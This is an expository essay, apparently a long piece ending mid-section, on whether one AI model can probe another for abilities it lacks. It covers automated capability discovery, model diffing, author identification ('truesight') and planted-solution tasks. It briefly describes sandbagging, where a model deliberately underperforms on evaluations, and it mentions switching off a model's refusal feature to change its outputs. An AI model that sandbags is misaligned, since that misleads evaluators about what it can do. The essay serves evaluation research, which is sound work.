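# Whether an AI model can discover capabilities in another model that it lacks itself

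## How one model probes another, and what it means for a capability to lie beyond the prober

Capability evaluation is the study of what AI models can do. Its standard tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that people write and use to score a model. In recent years, researchers have also begun using AI models to write the questions and mark the answers. One model, the *prober*, invents tasks for another, the *target*, and judges how the target did. It is not obvious whether a prober can discover an ability in the target that the prober itself lacks.

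One model is used to probe another partly to save human effort. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoSciBench* that a benchmark for scientific work takes so much time, labour and expertise to build that it is hard to keep in step with the systems it measures. Their own system generates tasks, records how AI agents attempt them, and revises the tasks when an agent finds a shortcut. The agents' average accuracy on the generated tasks was 22.4 percentage points lower than on human-curated ones in computational biology, and 25.5 points lower in materials science. Evaluators need tasks hard enough to leave room at the top of the scale. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a system card for Mythos 5.1, a public account of the model's tests. It classified one result as inconclusive, partly because the evaluation appeared saturated, with scores already near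 the maximum.

The other reason is that a benchmark covers only what its writers thought to include. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) listed "capability overhang" among the limits of evaluation, meaning that models sometimes have abilities that nobody in the research community has noticed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, say the difficulty is that evaluators have to know which capabilities to look for. They suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people would miss. A prober that proposes thousands of tasks might at least test for a wider range of capabilities than a team of people can.

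The developer of a small or old model can probe it with a stronger model, which can solve the tasks itself and compare the target's answers with its own. No stronger prober exists for the strongest model in existence, so its developer has to use a weaker model, the same model, a rival's model of about equal strength, or people.

Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model. In the company's automated behavioural audit, an investigator model steers the target through about 1,150 scenarios, most of them handwritten, and a judge model scores the target's conduct. The investigator had always been a variant of an earlier frontier model with reduced guardrails. Mythos Preview was "far more effective" than its predecessors at eliciting surprising and concerning behaviour, so Anthropic ran the investigations twice, once with the older Claude Opus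 4.6 as investigator and judge and once with Mythos Preview in both roles. The specific findings changed with the investigator, but the overall trends between models stayed the same. The audit examines a model's behaviour rather than its capabilities, but it gives a reason to expect that a weaker prober will elicit less.

### Automated Capability Discovery, step by step

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) present the most explicit design for exploring a model's abilities in this way. They call the prober the scientist and the target the subject. The design borrows from research on open-endedness, which studies algorithms that keep producing novel things instead of pursuing one fixed goal.

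The method is a loop that draws on an archive of tasks. The archive starts with only trivial tasks, such as repeating the words "Hello, world!". On each pass, the program shows the prober a sample from the archive, including the full code of one task the target has already solved, and asks it for a new task.

The prober answers with a task family, which is a short Python program containing two concrete tasks of the same sort, instructions for the target, and a scoring function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The prober also names the capability the family measures and estimates its difficulty for a human on a five-point scale. It then has up to five rounds of revision, in which it sees how the target did on the draft. It is instructed to look for ambiguities, answers leaked into the question, and ways to score without doing the task. It can also make the task harder or easier.

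The new family then goes through a novelty filter. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, finds the five archived families most similar to the new one. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, classifies the new family as "interestingly new" or not compared with those five. Every experiment used GPT-4o for this step, regardless of which model proposed the tasks.

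The target attempts the tasks five times, reasoning step by step before each answer, and must succeed at least 60% of the time. The scoring function can check tasks with a single right answer in code. For stories, designs and arguments, it uses a judge, also built on GPT-4o, which reads the instructions and the submission and returns yes or no. Lu and colleagues record consistent success as a discovered capability and consistent failure as a failure mode. Both go into the archive, and the loop repeats.

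The "prober" in this method has several parts. One model devises and writes the task, GPT-4o judges whether the task is new, and either code or GPT-4o judges whether the target succeeded.

### GPT-4o as its own prober

In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both prober and target. In 5,000 generations it produced 1,330 families that passed the novelty filter, at a total cost of about $450. About 20% of its proposals were still passing near the end of the run, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the method had not exhausted GPT-4o's capabilities. The tasks fell into 25 clusters, including legal drafting, recipes, poetry, music notation and logic puzzles. Under automated scoring, GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 54.8% in advanced mathematics to 100% in several clusters, including legal interpretation.

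GPT-4o solved a version of Einstein's riddle (five houses, five owners, 17 clues) that Lu and colleagues could not find online. It also got an arithmetic problem wrong, answering 10 when asked to start from 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, which gives 12.

To check the tasks and the automated scoring, Lu and colleagues surveyed people with chatbot experience. Each participant saw a task's description, its instructions and GPT-4o's answer, and had at most two minutes to judge them. The participants found 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers agreed with the automated scoring at an F1 of 0.86, where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and 1 is perfect agreement. *Beyond Benchmarking*, an earlier workshop version, gives 0.9. The automated scoring passed bad answers more often than it failed good ones.

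People and the automated judge agreed less on the tasks that people rated "Very Difficult". As rated difficulty rose, the share of answers that people accepted fell steeply, while the share that the judge accepted hardly changed. Either the judge was accepting bad answers on hard tasks, or people with two minutes and no special training were rejecting good ones. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations. A capability that the prober lacks would most likely appear among the hard tasks, where the survey gives the least assurance that the judge is reliable.

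One of the showcased successes illustrates the problem. GPT-4o, as prober, described an object by its projections. The front view is "a square base with a triangular top", with the base 4 units on each side and the triangle 3 units high. The side view is 4 units wide and 5 units tall, including the triangle. Read literally, the object is 7 units tall from the front and 5 from the side, which is impossible. A more charitable reading is that the square is the footprint, which makes the object a block 2 units high with a 3-unit roof. GPT-4o, as target, answered that it was a square pyramid with a height of 3 and a total height of 5, which leaves out the block. The example still passed the automated scoring, and Lu and colleagues picked it by hand as a surprising feat of spatial reasoning.

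The researchers picked it by hand because their attempts to automate that step had failed. Survey participants marked about 37% of the results as surprising, too many for their answers to serve as a filter. When the researchers asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, it flagged trivial successes and missed failures that the researchers themselves found odd.

In the paper, GPT-4o probed itself and Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model from Meta, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet probed GPT-4o. Using Claude as the prober changed the character of the tasks. No pairing had a prober clearly weaker than its target, so the paper does not directly test the case that developers of the strongest models face.

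Later systems took the design in other directions. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) keeps much of the wording of the prober's instructions and evolves the tasks together with the models that attempt them. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for recurring failures. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to divide mathematics into 78 capabilities and to write 8,529 tasks with reference solutions. The pipeline then had o4-mini check its own solutions, and discarded any task that the model judged unsolved or wrongly solved. This is sensible quality control, but to the extent that this check works, the remaining tasks are ones that the prober can do.

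### A definition of "beyond the prober"

To say that a target has a capability the prober lacks, we need to define what having a capability means. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, treat this as a philosophical problem in its own right. For practical purposes, a *capability* can mean reliable success on a kind of task under stated conditions, including the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines a capability as a regularity in a model's behaviour across structurally similar samples, rather than a single result or the name of a benchmark. *Elicitation* is whatever the evaluator does to get the model to show the capability, such as prompting, supplying tools, sampling many answers or training the model further.

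Write p(M, T, c) for the rate at which model M succeeds on fresh tasks of kind T under conditions c, and choose a threshold θ that counts as reliable. Then a capability lies *beyond the prober* when

p(target, T, c) ≥ θ and p(prober, T, c) < θ,

with the same c and the same θ on both sides.

A model probing itself can never find a capability beyond the prober, because the prober's and the subject's success rates are the same number. The GPT-4o run instead tested whether a model can devise, set up and grade tasks that mostly lie within its own range. That is useful to know, but it doesn't settle the harder question of whether a model can discover capabilities it lacks.

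Under this definition, a few attempts are not enough to show that a capability lies beyond the prober. If two copies of one model each have a true success rate of 60%, and passing requires at least three successes in five attempts, each copy passes with probability 0.68. If one copy is the target and the other the prober, the chance that the target passes and the prober fails is 0.68 × 0.32, or about 22%. Each such result would seem to reveal a capability beyond the prober, though none can exist between identical models. Two tasks per family, as in Automated Capability Discovery, are weak evidence of any regularity. Afkanpour and colleagues wrote between 80 and 120 tasks for each capability.

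Suppose the prober solves a certain kind of problem on 10% of its attempts. If it gets thirty independent attempts and a program that recognises a correct answer, it has about a 96% chance of finding at least one solution. Whether the ability lies beyond the prober therefore depends on the test conditions. The definition requires the same conditions for both models but doesn't specify what they should be. An example in Barnett and Thiergart shows how misleading a comparison under different conditions can be. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. With new scaffolding (the surrounding code that gives a model tools and a way of working), it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. If an evaluator had tested GPT-4 Turbo as prober with the old scaffolding and as target with the new scaffolding and a single attempt,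 the target would have appeared to outperform the prober by 66 percentage points, even though they were the same model.

An ability that the prober shows only when given thirty attempts, though, is not much harder for it to discover in another model. If the prober can find the answer through a long search, it can use that answer as the key and then give the target one attempt at the same problem.

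A prober may also fail because it lacks a fact. For example, it may be unable to answer questions about a file format published after its training data end, while the target knows the format and answers well. Given the specification, the prober does as well as the target. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of multimodal models, offers a way to distinguish missing knowledge from missing skill. It measures a model's performance on a task as it stands ("natural capability") and again with the prerequisites correctly supplied ("intrinsic capability"). If the prober's score jumps when it gets the missing facts, it lacked knowledge. If the score stays low, it lacks the skill or some prerequisite that nobody listed. Under closed-book conditions the capability lies beyond the prober in either case, but evaluators should report which case they found, because a document can supply missing knowledge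 but not missing skill.

A prober can be weaker overall but better in one field. "Weaker" describes an average over many kinds of task, while whether a capability lies beyond the prober depends on one kind of task. Suppose a prober scores 40% on a broad exam and the target 70%, but on questions of Latin metre the prober scores 80% and the target 50%. When this prober examines the target's Latin metre, it is the expert, so its success is no evidence that weak probers can discover capabilities they lack. Strong models do lead one another in different areas, as Afkanpour and colleagues found for o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet within mathematics. A study of a weak prober and a strong target therefore has to test the prober on each kind of task in which it claims to have discovered a capability, whatever the two models' overall scores.

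### Being stronger, being able, being unable

A prober's report on a target can contain claims that need quite different evidence, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Suppose both models take a mixed exam of 500 questions with a reliable answer key, and the target gets 400 right while the prober gets 300. The result shows that the target is stronger on that exam, and the prober did not have to invent anything to obtain it. But the result does not show which abilities account for the difference, so a developer who wants to know whether the target can, for example, find a new class of security flaw learns very little from it.

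Establishing what the target can do requires a named kind of task, stated conditions and a series of verified successes. Barnett and Thiergart describe such results as lower bounds, because once a system has done something, its developers know that it can do at least that much. They add that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one setting carries over to another, so the bound holds most firmly for tasks like those in the test.

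Claims that a target cannot do something are much harder to support than claims that it can. A target may fail because it lacks the ability, but also because the task is broken, the prompt is poor, five attempts were too few, or the model deliberately underperformed, which evaluators call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart argue that current evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluation has drawn out the best a model can do. The prober's prompt in Automated Capability Discovery includes a similar warning that when a target failed an earlier task, either the target could not solve it or the task was badly implemented.

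A weak prober can support claims about a stronger model's failures much more easily than claims about abilities beyond its own. It can detect an arithmetic mistake, for example, because it can do the arithmetic itself. It can therefore report many surprising failures without finding any ability that it lacks. Lu and colleagues count Llama 3 8B's failures as genuine discoveries for GPT-4o because GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff is October 2023 and the Llama version they used came out in July 2024. The failures were new information for GPT-4o, but they don't show that it found an ability it lacked itself. That would require evidence that the target can do a kind of task that the prober fails under the same conditions.

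### The chance of a discovery

Take one capability that the target has and the prober lacks, and one run of a method like the one above. For the run to reveal the capability, the prober must think of a task that calls for it, write that task in a valid form, have the target actually show the ability, and recognise the success. The chance of discovery is the product:

P(discovery) = P(think) × P(valid | think) × P(show | think, valid) × P(recognise | think, valid, show)

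The upright bar means "given". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prober thinks of a suitable task with probability 0.3 and, if it does, writes a valid version with probability 0.5. Given a valid task, the target shows the ability with probability 0.8. Given a real success, the prober recognises it with probability 0.7. The chance that all four steps succeed is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.084, or about one in twelve, which is much lower than the probability of any single step.

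Making one step certain to succeed divides the overall chance of success by that step's old probability, so perfecting the least likely step helps most. A prober that always thought of the task would raise the overall chance from 0.084 to 0.28, while perfect elicitation would raise it only to 0.105. When Anthropic's staff write most of the scenarios for an audit, they do part of the thinking for the prober, which is the step where improvement helps most in this example.

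Each factor is conditional on those before it, which limits how far existing results can be used to estimate them. The validity figure of 0.922 from the human survey is an average over the tasks that GPT-4o proposed for itself, most of which it could also do. The formula needs the chance that a task is valid given that the prober has thought of something it cannot do, and the survey does not isolate such tasks. Similarly, the F1 of 0.86 for recognition averages over easy and hard tasks. The chance that the target shows the ability depends on the elicitation, which was light in Automated Capability Discovery: step-by-step reasoning, five attempts and at most 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per response. For the chance of thinking of the task, 20% of proposals still counted as new, so GPT-4o had not run out of new tasks. This does not show what share of its abilities it had covered, because nobody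 has a complete list to compare with.

Repeated runs can make up for a low chance of discovery, but only if the prober doesn't miss the same abilities every time. If thirty runs were independent, each with a 0.084 chance of success, at least one would succeed about 93% of the time. But the 0.3 in the example could mean either that the prober thinks of any given ability in three runs out of ten, or that it thinks of the same three abilities in ten on every run and never of the other seven. In the second case, those seven are blind spots, and no number of runs will raise the share discovered above 30%. When Lu and colleagues restarted their method from three random seeds, for 500 generations each, the tasks covered much the same areas every time. They interpreted this as a stable "capability signature" of the target, but because GPT-4o was both prober and target, the pattern could equally reflect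 what the prober tends to think of.

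## Thinking of an ability one does not have

Extra runs do not help a prober with its blind spots, and there is an argument that every ability the prober lacks must be one. It goes like this:

1. To test for an ability, a prober must describe it.
2. To describe an ability, a prober must have the concept of it.
3. A model that lacks an ability also lacks the concept of it.
4. Therefore a prober never tests for an ability that it lacks.

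The conclusion follows from the premises. If the premises were true, P(think) would be zero for every capability the prober lacks, and skill in writing or grading tasks could not make up for that.

Premise 1 is false as it stands. A task tests every ability needed to do it, whether or not the person who set it had those abilities in mind. A teacher who sets a handwritten essay on the French Revolution also tests handwriting. Someone does eventually have to describe the ability, because until then a success is recorded only as a good answer, but they can do so after the test.

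Premise 2 is harder to deny, but a concept with very little content is enough to satisfy it. A speaker can use the phrase "whatever lets her tell the twins apart" to refer to an ability by what it achieves, even with no idea how it works.

People can test for abilities they lack, which casts doubt on premise 3. People with perfect pitch can name a note without hearing another one for reference. Someone who can't do this can still test for it by pressing a piano key out of the other person's sight, asking them to name the note, and checking the answer against the key. Mathematicians asked for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for about 350 years before anyone could supply one. In both cases, whoever sets the task can specify the result without knowing how to achieve it. Premise 3 is especially doubtful for language models, since they learn from text by people whose abilities they may not share.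 For example, a text-only model cannot hear, but it can explain perfect pitch and write out the piano test.

### What a weaker chess player can predict

The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a greater-than-human intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it because neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story. An author can't work out what a character much cleverer than himself would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, illustrated this problem with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, explains that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't do that, but they knew it would choose moves aimed at winning, and the better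 they made it, the more confident they could be that it would win.

Your belief that Deep Blue will beat you is more than a summary of your beliefs about its moves. The article illustrates this with a hypothetical second player, RandomBlue. On each turn, you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are then the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue.

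A prober can use this kind of knowledge to prompt a target to win from a given position, or to find an input that crashes a given program, even if the prober can do neither itself.

Chess is a favourable case, however, because the rules list the possible results in advance. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but does know that the program won't overturn the board. Outside a game, no such list exists. Results also describe abilities only coarsely. The novice can ask whether the program wins, but won't ask whether it can draw a rook ending when a pawn down, because he doesn't know that such endings are a separate skill. Even if he watches the program do it, he may record only that the game was drawn.

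### Abilities nobody thought to name

So the sceptical argument fails as a general proof, but it still applies to abilities that nobody has named. A prober's training data describes most of the abilities that people have words for, including many that the prober lacks, so being weaker than the target may not be much of a handicap in thinking of them. The data doesn't describe abilities that people have never written about, perhaps because people don't have them or have them only faintly.

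Recognising authors came close to being an ability that nobody thought to test for. Scholars had long attributed disputed texts by their style, but standard evaluations of language models did not test whether a model could name the writer of an unpublished draft. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, a few people with access to its base model (the version trained only to continue text, before further training turns it into a chat assistant) reported that it could. One was using it as a writing assistant, and the character it simulated kept insisting, correctly, that he had written the text himself. Another gave it two draft paragraphs of a blog post, and after about two rounds of continuation it produced a link to her drafts folder with her name in it. Users called the ability "truesight".

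These users were not testing for anything, which also counts against premise 1. An ordinary evaluation would probably have missed the ability even if it had used the right texts, because chat models of the time tended to decline speculative guesses, and a test with a fixed question gives a model little opportunity to offer a guess unprompted. The reports are weak evidence, though. People pass on the correct guesses and forget the wrong ones, and a draft can contain clues that its author has stopped noticing. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (2023), a bibliography on the website of the essayist Gwern, has since gathered many more such reports, several of them about Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026.

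Once the ability had a name, researchers could build tests for it. One task in *AIDBench* (2024) gives the model a paper's abstract and a list of others, and the model must pick those most likely to have the same author. A variant of the prompt tells the model to ignore topic and focus on features such as punctuation, rare words and spelling mistakes. In both versions the model matches texts from a list, which is a much narrower task than naming a stranger from their writing.

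Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested whether models could identify an author from a single text. Their largest set was 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. One researcher, who had been a programme chair of the conference, ran this part of the study alone. The models received one review at a time, without web access, tools or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55.4% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon 37.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4%.

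At a threshold of 50%, and with both models at high reasoning effort, Fable 5.2 can name these reviewers and DeepSeek cannot. Yet DeepSeek is able to express the question "who wrote this?", and it could have posed the task if it had come up with the idea and someone had supplied the reviews and the answers. The discovery took so long because evaluators hadn't thought to ask the question.

The results also show how easy it is to misdescribe a new ability. Calling this one "recognising style" would be too narrow. Desai and colleagues tested Opus 5.5 on 34 recent papers. Given only five topic keywords and asked for two researchers who work on the problem, it named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers. Given the title and abstract, it did so for 53%. Given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right for 76%. The model evidently relies a good deal on knowing who works on what,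 so a test that told it to ignore topic would probably have understated what it can do.

In the other, older example, the missing idea concerned elicitation. In 2022 researchers already had plenty of arithmetic tests, and large models did badly on them. Without changing the models' weights, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then fed that reasoning back with a request for the final answer. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, it rose from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

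But accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, fell slightly, from 68.8% to 64.6%. On a puzzle about coin flips, it rose from 12.8% to 91.4%. Part of that jump had little to do with reasoning, because changing the phrase used to extract the answer raised plain prompting to 53.8%.

Earlier researchers had obtained similar improvements by showing models worked examples. Kojima and colleagues remark that the original work on that method did not report how the models did without examples. Researchers already had a name and a test for the ability but had not tried the right conditions. In the notation of the definition, they knew T but had the wrong c. This is rather encouraging for a weak prober, since it needs no skill at arithmetic to suggest that another model think step by step.

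### Recombining known tasks

If nobody has the concept of an ability, the simplest way for a prober to search for it is to combine tasks it already knows. A set of 100 known tasks yields 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, most of which nobody has tried. Lu and colleagues rely on something like this when they show the prober a sample of old tasks and ask for a new one. A combined task can require an ability that none of its parts requires, and the prober doesn't have to know that in advance.

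But the prober chooses which combinations to try, and a model judges which ones are interestingly new. Both choices can favor familiar tasks. In *The Token Games*, for instance, the models that set each other puzzles had preferred topics. The search is also limited by the texts available to it. Combining two familiar tasks, "name the author of this famous passage" and "continue this draft", comes close to truesight. But in Lu and colleagues' method, the prober writes the task's data as well as its instructions, and a draft it invents has no human author to identify. A real test of truesight would therefore need texts from outside, however the tasks were combined.

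### Comparing two models

A prober can also give two models the same prompts and look for systematic differences in their outputs, a procedure known as model diffing. If the prober compares another model's answers with its own, an ability it lacks might show up as answers it cannot reproduce.

In *VibeCheck* (2024), GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts, each with the answers of two models, and proposes dimensions along which the models differ. The method then tests whether these dimensions are valid, and generates more where they fail to account for users' preferences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pipeline. It runs 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, through both models. A language model lists the differences within each pair of answers, the program groups similar differences,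 and a language model summarizes each group as a hypothesis of the form "Model A does X more".

The hypotheses then faced 500 prompts that had played no part in producing them. For each pair of answers, a judge model decided whether the behaviour was stronger in A, stronger in B, or not a difference between them. Kempf and colleagues score a hypothesis in two ways:

frequency = pairs where the judge saw a difference / all pairs

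accuracy = pairs where the difference went the predicted way / pairs where the judge saw a difference

A hypothesis's accuracy and frequency can differ widely. For one tested model, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that the researchers had trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 pairs in 500. The comparison also showed that the retrained model's answers averaged 68 tokens, against 496 for the original, a difference nobody had introduced on purpose.

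Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview release and found that the preview used more tables and mathematical notation, changes that Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed that tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview's answers, up from 0.7%, and typeset equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. These differences were discovered without a prior concept of them. But using tables often is a habit, and the older version could presumably draw a table if asked. To show that a difference in behaviour reflects a difference in capability, someone still has to give both models the task directly.

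In the most instructive test, the researchers compared Google's Gemma 2 9B with a copy trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither the pipeline nor a rival method, which uses patterns in a third model's internal activity as it reads the answers, found the assumption. Both reported instead that the copy's answers were shorter and worse. Later inspection showed that few of the WildChat prompts could have revealed the assumption, and that it rarely appeared even in the answers to those.

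The same difficulty applies to rare abilities. If an ability appears on one prompt in 5,000, a set of 1,000 prompts has about an 18% chance of eliciting it at least once, and one instance is not enough to form a group. Truesight would very likely have gone unnoticed.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares performance more directly. It looks for contexts in which existing text is easier for one model to generate than for another, such as the "were" in "if you were". No judge has to decide which model did better, because the text itself provides the right answer. But the differences it finds are very fine-grained, and skill with conditional verbs is much narrower than an ability that a developer would want to hear about.

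If the models' outputs don't reveal a difference, their internal activity may. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that comparing a model's activity before and after training on a narrow subject reveals the subject. Models with different architectures are harder to compare because their internal states do not correspond directly. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a network that learns from two such models at once and breaks their activity down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Earlier tools of this kind tended to match every feature to one in the other model, even when the two did not truly correspond. The new tool has one section for features both models share and a separate section for each model's own. Researchers then suppress or amplify a feature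 to see whether the output changes.

When the tool compared Qwen3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B, it isolated a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing the feature made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. The tool found this feature in all five trials, and a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama in four of the five. However, a single comparison can produce thousands of features, few of which matter, and Anthropic had not yet tried the tool on frontier models. The underlying paper, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), presents the method as a first step that other methods have to validate.

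One of its findings shows that a feature exclusive to one model need not mean that the model has an extra ability. In that comparison, only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. With the refusal switched off, the model tried to give the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody" but soon began making them up, so the refusal had not been hiding an ability to recite them.

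Premise 2 still applies to all these comparisons in a weaker form, because a model or a person eventually has to look at a group of differences and describe what they have in common. VibeCheck instructs GPT-4o to propose dimensions that are "easily interpretable by humans". This makes sense if people are to use the results, but it favours differences for which people already have words.

### Asking the target, and watching people use it

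The target may be able to name abilities that the prober would not come up with, so the prober could ask it to propose tasks. Some evidence suggests that models have usable knowledge of their own abilities. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the usernames of Reddit accounts and asked it to rate its familiarity with each from 0 to 3. The ratings were better than the accounts' posting activity at predicting which accounts the model could identify from their comments. When one account it identified was paired with one it did not, the identified account had the higher rating about 89% of the time, and more posting activity 78% of the time.

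But the researchers had already thought of author identification when they asked. A model may rate its familiarity with a name fairly accurately and still never mention, unprompted, that it can recognise people by their prose. One can have an ability without the concept of it, or vice versa. Models' reports also differ in reliability. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did very badly at naming authors in every kind of text, yet gave the highest average confidence of the models tested.

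Transcripts of ordinary use have an advantage over all these methods, because users bring texts and purposes that no tester would have thought of. Truesight was discovered this way. A prober could read far more transcripts than any team of people and pick out answers that seem better informed than they should be. But a new model has no such transcripts until people are using it, which may be too late if the ability is dangerous.

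The reader also has to interpret surprising results. An opponent who sees Deep Blue play an unexpected move concludes that it has seen something good, but expects to win sooner if RandomBlue plays the same move. Similarly, a prober that finds a user's name in an answer has to decide whether the model recognised the user's writing, guessed luckily or got the name through a leak. In an early run of Desai and colleagues' study, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written, which could look in a transcript as if it had recognised their prose. The researchers therefore sent nearly all their queries through an interface that gave the model no information about the account.

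## Writing a valid task that the prober cannot solve

After thinking of an ability, a prober still has to write a task for it that has a right answer. In *AutoCode*, a study of AI models as setters of programming-contest problems, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that setting a problem "encompasses all the challenges of solving a problem, and then more". If this were true of every task, a prober could never write a valid task for an ability it lacks, so P(valid | think) would be zero for every such ability.

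An author can write a valid task without being able to solve it if they can check answers, or if they start with the answer and build the question around it. Some contests do require problem setters to supply a fast and correct solution.

### How a task can be harder than its author

A program that checks answers is often much simpler than one that finds them. To check a completed Sudoku, a program only has to confirm that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed digits are unchanged. The same few lines of code work even for a grid that the programmer could never solve. In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) had models write such checkers for one another. A checker also accepts answers that its author didn't foresee. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a puzzle that required a quine, an expression that evaluates to its own text. The Chinese model GLM-5.2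 found one with a different structure from the sample solution, and the checker accepted it.

Proof assistants extend this to mathematics. In the formal language Lean, for example, a computer can verify every step of a proof. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, show how a model could set theorems as tasks. They asked GPT-5 to prove in Lean that two natural numbers are equal if each divides the other. The proof did not compile, so they could record a failure even though they say they are not experts in Lean. The prober must still state the theorem correctly, because Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from what the prober meant.

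A checker can even encode an open problem. One such problem uses a rule that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Applying the rule repeatedly, starting from 1, gives 4, 2, 1 and then repeats. Nobody knows whether any other cycle exists. Henniger and Poesia point out that a program can verify a proposed cycle without containing any hint of how to find one. A model that found one would have an ability that the prober and everyone else lack, but we would learn nothing from a failure, because there may be no other cycle to find.

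A *planted solution* avoids that problem because the author chooses the answer first and builds the task around it. For example, a prober can multiply 101 by 103 and ask the target to factor 10,403, already knowing the answer. With larger primes, multiplication stays easy but factoring quickly becomes hard, so the prober can set problems that it couldn't solve if it hadn't chosen the primes itself.

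This lets the prober test for abilities beyond its own. It can increase the number of digits step by step and attempt problems of each size itself, without its notes, under the same conditions as the target. Once its own success rate falls below the threshold θ, it can check whether the target's is still above θ. If so, factoring numbers of that size is a capability that the target has and the prober lacks. This is a modest discovery, because the prober can already factor smaller numbers. Scaling also has an upper limit. Nobody has a practical way to recover two well-chosen 300-digit primes from their product, so the target's failure at that size would be uninformative.

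The same method works for any change that is easy to make but hard to reverse. A prober can encrypt a message and ask for the text, remove a line from a working program and ask for the repair, or insert a false step into a correct proof and ask where it is. The prober has to make sure that the task has only one right answer, or write a checker that accepts every right answer.

In a code-output task, the prober writes a short program, runs it to get the answer, and asks the target to predict what it prints. One example from Gould and colleagues asks for the remainder when 137 to the power of 25 is divided by 143. Python gives 111 immediately, whereas working it out by hand takes some number theory. Gould and colleagues also convert questions about grid routes, graph colouring and chess into code. For chess positions with up to seven pieces, a program can look up the best move in a database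 of perfect play, so a prober that plays badly can still set endgame questions with perfect answers. But Gould and colleagues acknowledge that a target that can run code can solve most of these tasks trivially. The tasks therefore test a model's reasoning only when it can't use such tools.

Zhou and colleagues get their answers by running two programs for each new contest problem. A model writes both an efficient solution and a brute-force solution, which tries every possibility, and the system accepts the problem only if the two programs agree on every test. Human experts judged 94% of the accepted problems correct. This filter works well for contest problems, but it rejects any problem the model cannot solve efficiently. Afkanpour and colleagues' pipeline had a similar effect when it discarded tasks that o4-mini judged unsolved.

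For some tasks, the brute-force solution would be all the prober needs. Suppose the target has to write a program that finds the two closest points in a set. For 1,000 points, the obvious method makes about 500,000 comparisons, which a computer does quickly. For a million points, it makes about 500 billion. A prober that knows only this method can check the target's program with it on thousands of small sets, then time the program on a million points. If the program is always right on the small sets and finishes the large one in a few seconds, the target has probably found a method that the prober doesn't know. To be surer, the prober can run its own slow program on the large set and compare the results.

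The answer can also come from records. In their test of author identification, Desai and colleagues knew who had written each peer review because the conference had kept the names, so they could set the task without having to recognise anyone's prose.

### When the checker is wrong

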